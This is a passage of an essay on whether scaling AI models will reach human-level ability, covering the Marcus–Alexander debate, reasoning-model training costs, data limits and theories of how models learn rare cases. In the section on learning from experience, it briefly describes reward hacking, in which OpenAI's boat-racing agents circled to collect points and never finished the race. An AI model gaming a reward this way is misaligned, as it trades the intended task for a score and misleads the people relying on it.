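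The computer scientists Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque argue in *Machines like Us* (2022) that rare cases deserve more weight than their numbers suggest. People do most everyday things by routine. On their account, people fall back on common sense when the routine fails. Someone whose front door key snaps in the lock has probably never practised for it, but knows that houses have back doors, that neighbours have telephones and that locksmiths charge more at night. If that account is right, a test made up of ordinary cases mostly measures routine, and a system could score very well on it without common sense. This is a good reason to test unusual cases separately. But a system might still learn common sense from examples, since people have also written a great deal about what they did when things went wrong.

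### From a small network to a large one

Marcus's proof covers networks that train each connection independently, and the copying failure arises when each digit or word has its own unit. Marcus discusses avoiding the failure by passing the digits one at a time through the same connection, so that anything the network learns about one digit applies to all of them. He objects that this is just an ordinary copying program built out of network parts.

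Modern language models do something similar, however, by applying the same parameters at every position in a text. They also break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, down to single characters if necessary, so "outgorbacheved" reaches the model as a string of familiar parts. By the 1998 definition, the word may not lie outside the training space. The proof therefore does not show that large language models must fail on new words. Marcus could say that such designs implicitly build in symbols. That may be right as a theory of the mind, but it would not be a reason to expect scaling them to fail.

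The failure could still carry over for other reasons. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) cites a model with 2 billion parameters that still got many multiplications wrong after researchers trained it on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus wrote that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws but not for multiplication. This is fair evidence that a network can get close to a rule without learning it. But this was one small model from 2023, and only tests on large models can show whether they have the same weakness.

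The multiplication example also shows how much broader the meaning of "outlier" has become. The 1998 definition was exact, and anyone could check whether the training set had a 1 in the last place. In a five-digit multiplication, the model has already seen each digit in its position, so the problem is an ordinary case under that definition. Marcus's later test is whether something is far enough from the training examples, but he gives no way to measure the distance. Developers also keep their training data secret, so a critic can call any failure an outlier after the fact and attribute any success to something similar in the data.

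One remedy is to name the hard kinds of problem in advance and write new questions of each kind for every new model. Marcus did the first part with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, listing biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and avoiding non sequiturs. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, asks for a benchmark that models keep failing, which someone should be able to build if these problems will stay hard.

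### Alexander and Marcus

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the failures don't last. For *My Bet*, in June 2022, he gave a later version of GPT-3 nine of Marcus's prompts that GPT-2 had failed. One prompt asked for the total number of cookies when there is one on each of four plates. GPT-2 had given 24, and the newer model gave four. It got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one of them, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." The later version scored four and a half out of six.

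Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer had gone up. But he argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that what matters is whether the general problems remain, and he thought the models still lacked any understanding of the world. He also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, and so could not have noticed any answers that had got worse. When Davis ran the full set, he found a much smaller improvement.

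Davis's objection is a good one. A language model's output is partly random. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly. It will get about ten wrong, and if someone asks those ten again, it will get about five right. It will seem to have fixed half its mistakes even though the model hasn't changed. Marcus's method has the opposite bias, because anyone who keeps looking for failures will find some in any imperfect system. But he and Davis published all of their roughly 150 GPT-3 examples, so readers can see how often the model succeeded.

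According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 later answered all 15 prompts correctly. A model with an even chance on each would do that about once in 33,000 attempts. The prompts had been public for years, and commenters suspected that GPT-4 had trained on them. Another commenter noted that the published versions mostly contained wrong answers, so training on them would not obviously help. GPT-4 did just as well when someone reworded a couple of the prompts.

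Alexander's second reply, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, is that he does not see how the failures show that bigger models will stop short of human level. GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better than the much smaller GPT-2, and the brain, by a guess he calls irresponsible, has a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He suspects that understanding the world is pattern-matching at a deeper level, and that people reach it gradually too, though he puts himself at close to 50-50 on this.

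Marcus answered in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had offered evidence, not proof. He put the chance that AI needs a fundamentally new approach at 90% (Alexander said 60%) and the chance that it must include symbol manipulation at 80% (Alexander said 34%). He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a later GPT that was only bigger could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

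Alexander and Marcus had the same argument about image generators. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to follow at least three of five odd requests, such as one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Early systems tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o managed all five, although it still failed on a longer request. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus concedes the bet but disputes that AI has mastered such requests. He found half a dozen new failures within an hour. Asked for a one-armed person and a bicycle with no wheels, among other things, GPT-4o drew a man with two arms and a bicycle with one wheel. Marcus expects such failures to still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

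The lipstick, arms and wheel examples support the critics' case better than most of the word puzzles do, because each time the system replaced an explicit exception with something more usual. They also support Alexander's case, since the lipstick problem went away. The exchange includes no failure rate on new requests of fixed difficulty, so both men can still be right about their own examples.

### Marcus in 2026

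Marcus now thinks the AI industry is coming to accept his view. AI companies surround their models with harnesses, programs that let the models run code, use other tools and check results. In a post on X in May, Marcus (2026) called this trend "absolute vindication" of his 30-year argument that symbolic tools have to be part of the solution, though he does not think they are all of it. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praises a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, but adds that the approach is only a starting point and that this system was purpose-built. In his November post, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, which is mainly about money, he accepts that reliability may be improving but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions being spent.

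Defenders of scaling can reply that much of the progress came from the networks themselves. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem and check their answers before replying, are still language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. Tools also solve only part of the outlier problem. A calculator multiplies correctly, but the model still has to notice that a question calls for one, and a calculator can't help it recognize when the usual rule doesn't apply.

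## The view that scale helps but needs new methods

Some of the people who helped prove that scaling works doubt that it will be enough to reach human level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that showed how much neural networks gain from data and computing power. He expects larger models to keep improving, but he thinks something is wrong with how they learn. Others who share that view disagree about what is missing.

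### Sutskever's return to research

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that making models a hundred times larger would change things but not transform everything. He thinks the basic fault is that models generalise much worse than people. His example is a model that does very well on hard tests. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it introduces a second one, and when the programmer points that out, it brings back the first.

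Sutskever compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also take ideas for training tasks from the benchmarks, which would improve models' scores more than their ability to do real work.

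One possible reply is that people only seem to learn quickly because they inherit abilities that evolved over many generations. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. His conclusion is plausible, though people could have evolved general skills, such as planning, that they use in mathematics.

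He says he has ideas about the better method but won't discuss them in public. He does want continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release, like a bright 15-year-old starting a job. The parameters of today's models normally stay fixed once training ends, so a model that encounters an exception one day can take it into account the next day only if someone has added a note about it to the input.

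Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion and may be close to showing its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Gilad (2026), in the newspaper's Hebrew edition, writes that the product is meant to overcome the memory limits of current models and adapt to each user in real time. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company has also obtained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform. Sutskever sees no contradiction between seeking new methods and acquiring more computing power. The researchers who invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used at most 64 graphics chips per experiment, so in his view a new idea may take little computing power to demonstrate, but building the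 best possible system with it still takes a lot.

### World models, experience and concepts

LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, especially in response to an action. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a summary and predicts the next summary rather than every pixel or word. A system watching a tree in the wind would not have to predict each leaf. A second system would try out actions and learn from the results. Transformer reports that a robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen.

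Ignoring detail is risky in rare cases, because a detail that is almost always irrelevant may be the one that matters. For example, what looks like a leaf on the road could be a child's glove.

Language models may already contain world models of a sort, as the network trained on Othello moves seemed to. But Transformer describes a later study in which researchers trained models that gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, yet the street map they recovered from inside the models contained nonsensical routes. A driver with such a map would be fine on the usual roads but might get lost if a street were closed.

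Dedicated world models are still at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic scenes from a description, but a program can explore them for only a few minutes and do little except move around. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If world models succeed, scaling will probably be part of the reason.

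David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants systems to learn from experience without imitating people at all. He studied under Sutton and shares his belief that intelligence comes from trial and error. In April Silver raised more than $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. The precedent for this approach is AlphaZero, whose way of learning might be useful for predicting the shape of a protein even though its chess skills would not.

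This proposal deals well with the shared errors that an imitator picks up, because acting on a false belief can reveal that it is wrong. But getting enough experience is difficult. AlphaZero could easily play millions of games, each with a clear result, but a hospital can't generate experience that way. Rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

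Yuan Cao proposes a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to a program that manipulates explicit concepts. Marcus has long wanted something similar. Cao thinks people keep revising a web of concepts, while a language model with fixed parameters can only recombine what it has stored. His method is aimed fairly directly at informative exceptions, where a learner has to change its beliefs, but there is little evidence so far that it works. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, says its system suggested a lattice like a butterfly's wing when an engineer asked for a strong, flexible and light printed sheet. Transformer's reporter and her editor each tried the problem on Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and it produced something that looked similar. Scientists had published work on such lattices for decades.

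Cao compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however densely woven. The comparison is weak for a related reason, since it doesn't show how much a model misses or whether a different design would have fewer gaps.

Hassabis gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. His view is harder to prove wrong than the others, and his company can pursue both scaling and new ideas. OpenAI is also hedging by hiring Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new designs.

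### What produced the gains since 2024

The largest recent change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Unlike earlier language models, they were trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and wrote out their reasoning at length before answering.

In a common version of the training, the model attempts the same mathematics problem several times and a program marks each final answer 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the group:

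$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the mark for attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average mark. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes every step of the right attempts more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore can't teach a model to handle an exception it never gets right by chance.

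Reinforcement learning that scores only the final result is also wasteful. As Sutskever explained to Patel, an attempt may contain thousands of steps, yet it gets only one score, at the end. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game is over.

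The longer working uses computing power each time someone asks a question, in addition to the power used in training. A model that writes 30,000 words of working uses far more computation than one that answers at once. It can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

Progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. This suggests that reasoning accounts for more than half of the recent pace, but the comparison isn't controlled, because companies moved their money and their best researchers to reasoning models.

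Whether these gains count as scaling depends on the step. Rewarding correct answers, instead of only predicting text, changed the basic method, while spending ten times as much on those rewards the next year was scaling. Sutskever told Patel that he "wouldn't even call it scaling", because the question is whether this is the most productive use of the computers.

The gains are evidence against the claim that larger text predictors would have been enough, though they fit Sutton's broader lesson. Future progress depends on how far the new method can go before it also becomes too expensive.

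### The price of more reinforcement learning

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models to estimate how much computing power it takes to improve them. On a hard mathematics contest, letting a model use 100 times as much computing power to work out its answers typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the improvement. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much. The results for two successive models, o1 and o3, fit this estimate: a 10,000-fold increase in training compute took the score from about 26% to 88%.

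With the original kind of training on text, each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing power than the one before. Ord calculated that an equal gain from reinforcement learning would need about a million-fold increase in computing power.

The early increases in reinforcement learning took little extra computing power because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as text training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, and expected perhaps one more jump before further gains required much more computing power overall.

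More than a year later, the slowdown he expected has not shown up in the overall results. Epoch AI still described the rise since 2024 as a straight line in its November 2026 figures. This weakens his forecast more than his ratio, because companies can improve models in other ways, including better training methods. His ratio came mostly from one company's results on one contest, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing-power axis of its original chart.

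He also predicted that more of the progress would come from working for longer, and some of the most impressive results seem to fit that prediction. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents were involved. If they all ran the whole time, that adds up to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

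Ord worried that companies pay for training once but pay on every question when a model works for longer. Epoch AI accepts his reasoning but replies that these costs are falling fast, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, more recently estimated that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold each year, across five benchmarks. For example, scoring 75% on a doctorate-level science test cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a task that needed 100 times more computation would return to its old price in under two years.

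Other ways of measuring show much smaller price falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate substantially. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price falls ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

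Roodman and Zhu can both be right, because matching last year's result quickly gets cheaper, while people who want this year's best result keep buying more computation. Roodman's figure also includes gains from better and smaller models, so it doesn't show that state-of-the-art results will become cheaper at the same rate.

### Computing power and text

The inputs to scaling are still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and computing performance per dollar has recently risen by about half each year. These two rates multiply to roughly fivefold, so most of the growth comes from higher spending.

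The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used for training. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If training keeps growing fivefold a year and chip supply 2.5-fold, the largest runs will need twice the share of the world's supply every year, unless they also last longer. This can continue for a while, but not indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, the top companies do not yet use much of the world's AI computing power. Capacity for running agents has grown faster, by 4.6 times in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This growth favours methods that use computation on each question.

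The supply of text is a harder limit. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human writing are useful for training, after allowing for quality and repeated use. Their range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text. Silicon Canals still cited those dates in September 2026.

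A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and 300 trillion is about 214 times as many. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, training on 300 trillion tokens takes about 46,000 (214 × 214) times as much computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a developer starting from Chinchilla would reach that level in a little under seven years, around the end of 2028.

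OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* objects that almost all of these models learned from the public web, which leaves out private data. That is a fair point about the total amount of data, and hospital records or company files might contain many exceptions that nobody posts online, but permission to use them may be hard to get. Repeating public text is easier, but Silicon Canals points out that it adds no new human observations. If only three web pages describe a rare illness, a model trained on them ten times still has only those three descriptions to learn from.

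Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, can fill some of the gap. It may make the gap worse if it isn't checked, because a model that answers "oak" nearly every time someone asks for a tree will write a training set with very few yews. A developer who can check the output can generate a million attempted proofs and keep the valid ones, some of which may be previously unknown. Practice environments similarly give a model tasks and mark the results, so the supply of examples depends on the supply of good tasks and reliable marking.

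Mukunda argues that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because they have plentiful data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Writing lacks clear right answers, and it can take years to learn whether a cancer treatment works. He concludes that AI's power is unlikely to keep growing at the present rate, since the remaining problems are the ones where intelligence helps less. Even where answers can be checked, someone has to think of the task, and a training environment designed around common problems will seldom produce unusual ones.

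### Whether a new method means a long wait

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that human-level AI could still be close even if the critics are right that something is missing. He lists the main advances behind today's models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning at the time of use in 2024. He then estimates how long the next one might take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer is nine years old, so the middle estimate for an equally important advance is nine more years.

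His figures match a simple formula. If $a$ years have passed since the last advance, the chance of still waiting after another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{still waiting}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

With $a = 9$, the chance of still waiting after three years is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance that the advance will have come by then. For an advance as important as deep learning, which is now 16 years old, it takes a little over five years to reach the same 25% chance. Alexander concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is needed should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

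The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another breakthrough like the transformer. The formula supports his claim that nobody can safely assume a long delay, but it gives little reason to expect a short one. If two ideas are missing, as Hassabis allows, and each has an independent 25% chance of being found within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

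The answer also depends heavily on where one starts in his list, which has a gap of 43 years between 1967 and 2010, then gaps of seven, five and two years. Progress may have sped up, but people also tend to remember small recent steps and forget small old ones. His entry for 2022, the training of chatbots on human ratings, is hardly as large a step as the neural network.

Alexander expects a new method to spread quickly once someone finds it, because companies already have the computers. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up. His argument is strongest for methods that can use existing data. World models need video that people are only now recording, and Silver's systems need places to gain experience, so having the computers already would not remove the whole delay.

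He also argues that new methods tend to arrive when old ones stop producing gains, and that progress then continues at about the same rate. The switch to reasoning models is good evidence for this. Companies made it after text training had become harder to extend, and Epoch AI's index then rose faster than before. But reasoning models were comparatively easy to adopt because they built on the language models that companies already had. A system that had to learn everything from its own experience would be a much bigger change.

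Scaled-up models might also find the missing method themselves. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning directly, because a model that can do research might invent a solution. He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks it will be hard for language models to get beyond the current paradigm. Others in the field expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

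## What training on average error does to rare cases

Training lowers an average, but its effect on a rare case depends first on how the loss scores each error. Suppose a bus ride takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten, and 60 minutes on the tenth, when a drawbridge is up. A model has to predict the time as a single number, $c$, and its loss is the square of its error. Its expected loss is

$$0.9\,(20-c)^2 + 0.1\,(60-c)^2$$

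The average squared error is lowest when the prediction is the mean, 24 minutes, though no ride takes 24 minutes. Weather models trained on squared error produce blurred forecasts for the same reason. If the loss were the absolute error, the best prediction would be 20 minutes, and the drawbridge would not affect it.

Language models use log loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gives the slow ride a probability of $q$, its expected loss is

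$$-0.9\ln(1-q) - 0.1\ln q$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.325, when $q = 0.1$, the true frequency. A model that gives the slow ride a 1% probability has a loss of 0.470, and one that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss the first time the bridge goes up. So the best model under log loss learns the whole distribution of outcomes, including the rare ones.

The model can reduce its loss further by learning to predict when the bridge opens. If it always predicted correctly and with certainty, its loss would fall by 0.325 per ride, to zero. But if the bridge opened only once in a thousand rides, the same ability would reduce the loss by only about 0.008 per ride. Training on log loss therefore favors learning rare exceptions, but each one reduces the average loss only slightly.

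Training on average error matters for rare cases when training time and parameters are limited. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that the average adjustment a fact causes during training is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later adjustments for common material can overwrite it. A model may then do better with a generic guess, for instance that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

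Rare answers can also disappear after training. Many systems choose each word by keeping the likeliest options until their probabilities reach a set total, and discarding the rest. If that total is 90% and fewer than 10% of bus rides are slow, a model that had learned the exact odds would still never predict a slow ride.

### Learning in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling laws on the idea that common things are worth learning first. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or skill that a model either has or lacks. The model learns the most frequently used piece first, then the next, and so on. The frequencies follow a power law, much as word frequencies do in ordinary text (a pattern known as Zipf's law):

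$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{Z}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of cases that depend on the $k$-th most common piece, $a$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and $Z$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each case depends on one piece, and lacking that piece always adds the same extra loss, $c$. A model with the first $n$ pieces then has a leftover loss, above the floor $L_\infty$, that comes entirely from the pieces it lacks:

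$$L_n - L_\infty = c\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; \frac{c}{Z}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{c}{aZ}\,n^{-a}$$

To get from pieces to data, suppose the model needs $\tau$ examples of a piece to learn it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D\,p_k$ examples of piece $k$, so the last piece it learns is the one for which $D\,p_n = \tau$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{D}{\tau Z}\right)^{1/(a+1)} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad L - L_\infty \propto D^{-a/(a+1)}$$

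If model size is the limit instead, and every piece takes up the same number of parameters, then $n$ grows in proportion to the parameter count, and the leftover loss falls as that count to the power $-a$.

With $a = 0.5$, eight times the data multiplies the number of pieces learned by $8^{2/3} = 4$. The rarest piece learned is then $4^{-1.5} = 1/8$ as frequent as before, and the remaining loss is $4^{-0.5} = 1/2$ of what it was.

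| Training data | Pieces learned | Frequency of the rarest piece learned | Leftover loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times | 4 times | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 64 times | 16 times | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 512 times | 64 times | 1/512 | 1/8 |

Scaling does reach the tail, and there is no frequency below which learning stops, so defenders of scaling can cite the third column. Critics can cite the first, where each halving of the remaining loss takes eight times as much data as the last. The average also improves while the worst cases stay the same, because the model's error on a piece it has not yet learned is as large after 512 times the data as it was at the start.

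The amount of data needed to halve the leftover loss depends heavily on $a$. It grows by a factor of $2^{1+1/a}$, which is four if $a$ is 1 but 2,048 if $a$ is 0.1. The choice of 0.5, which gives a factor of eight, is plausible. In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of the Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes between six and seven times as much data.

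### Poor but predictable

Toby Ord makes the critics' case in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). He cites a chart from Kaplan and colleagues in which cutting loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the computing power. Loss on that chart is proportional to computing power raised to the power $-0.05$, so halving it requires doubling the computing power 20 times. If accuracy is one divided by loss, the computing power required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists seldom consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow faster than about the third power. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, but Ord argues that they don't lower these powers.

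A million is much larger than the figures in the table partly because Ord halves the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. That part makes up most of Chinchilla's loss, so no amount of computing power could halve the whole. It is fairer to halve only the rest. By the corrected formula, that takes about 6.6 times the data and 7.3 times the parameters, or roughly 50 times the computing power, which is still a large increase for one halving.

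Ord says the laws show "poor but predictable scaling", but he doesn't think this makes investors foolish. Early supporters of scaling saw that a large company could pay for training runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and that the benefits might grow much faster than the loss fell. That would happen if the gains came in Branwen's rare but important decisions. We can't tell from the theory of pieces whether they do, because it weights each piece only by how often it comes up.

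### How well the theory fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether three particular digits of a 100-digit string include an odd or even number of 1s, and a label tells it which puzzle to solve. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, in rough order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The number of puzzles learned grew with the data about as predicted. With $a = 0.4$, the loss should have fallen as the number of training steps to the power $-0.29$, but it fell faster, with a measured power of $-0.45$.

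Michaud and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens of text. The models had almost no loss on most tokens, and the average came mainly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model had given the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. So a trained language model's average loss mostly measures its hard cases, though some of those are simply unpredictable. On most tokens the loss fell gradually as the models grew, without the sudden drop seen in the puzzles. They suggest that a typical token depends on several pieces at once, but concede that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is smooth and there are no pieces.

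The theory also predicts that if loss falls with model size to the power $-a$, it should fall with data to the power $-a/(a+1)$. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, the latter reasonably close to the predicted 0.25. With the corrected constants, however, the exponent for data is 0.366, well above the predicted 0.26. Even before the correction, Michaud and colleagues considered the evidence from different studies too messy to determine whether the prediction holds.

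Evidence from board games supports the order of learning but not the sudden steps. For *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes on four games. In Connect Four, the programs had the lowest error on the most frequent positions, even though these come early in the game and are much harder to work out by search. But error rose smoothly from common positions to rare ones, probably because positions in a game share many features.

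Several recent papers derive similar laws from other starting points. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, describe learning as a frontier that moves into the tail, with separate formulas for how far model size, data and computing power can push it. They show that whether a model needs one example of a pattern or fifty changes how much data it takes to reach a given point, but not the law's exponent. The exponent depends on the data, and loss falls faster when rare patterns make up less of the total. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, and this is the same kind of count as the number of pieces in a training set.

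These derivations assume a power law in the data, so a power law in the loss is not very surprising. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to explain where the data's power law comes from. He treats possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbours at random when the same rule covers both. At a critical density of links, the points form separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a piece. With more links, most points join one giant cluster, and learning means fitting a single function more and more finely rather than learning rarer and rarer pieces. A point with no links is an exception in the strictest sense, because no rule learned elsewhere applies to it and a model can only memorise it. Brill tested the theory only on simulated data.

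### Memorising a single example

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that on long-tailed data, achieving the best possible accuracy on new examples can require a model to memorise training examples. Statistics courses usually teach that such memorisation makes a model do worse on new examples.

Suppose a set of 50,000 bird photographs includes one owl seen from directly below. Such views might make up one in 50,000 photographs, in which case another will probably turn up and remembering the first will help. Or it could be a freak view that nobody will photograph again. A learner can't tell which from a single example. Ignoring every one-off avoids memorising the freaks but also loses the useful cases, and there are enough of those to matter when the data have a long tail of rare views. For the same reason, a good learner will memorise some mislabelled examples.

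Feldman gives a numerical case with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the $k$-th most common kind is proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind in the set. A learner that doesn't fit them will be about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner.

With ten equally common labels, even the best learner is wrong about 15% of the time. Almost all of these errors are on kinds of case that never appeared in training, which make up about 17% of new cases. The learner can only guess their labels, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten.

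Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures, then compared the networks that had trained on a given picture with those that hadn't. For about 32% of the pictures, training on the picture raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these memorised pictures from the training set lowered accuracy on new pictures by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, partly because some memorised pictures are mislabelled. But Feldman and Zhang also found that, for 1,298 of the 50,000 test pictures, correct labelling depended heavily on one particular training picture, which usually looked like the test picture.

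The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cites similar results for text. It also warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. It adds that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets.

Stopping a network from memorising makes it less accurate. Feldman cites networks trained with a privacy guarantee that prevents them from memorising any one person's data. They read 82.7% of house numbers correctly, compared with 92.8% for the same networks without the guarantee. His theory predicts that accuracy falls most for the groups that appear least often.

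All this counts against the idea that training on average error smooths exceptions away. On long-tailed data, a model has to memorise many exceptions to reach the lowest average error. But memorising an example mostly improves accuracy on others that closely resemble it. A network that has memorised the owl will recognise other owls from below, without having to change anything else it has learned about birds.

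### Rare facts in language models

Facts such as the year a museum opened are a good test of the theory, because a model can't work them out from general rules. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 on whether it existed, whether its details were right and whether it was relevant. For 16 open models, the scores roughly followed

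$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S + \text{constant}\big)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this formula, a topic with a tenth of the literature takes about twice as many parameters to reach the same score. Size and topic together explain about 60% of the variation.

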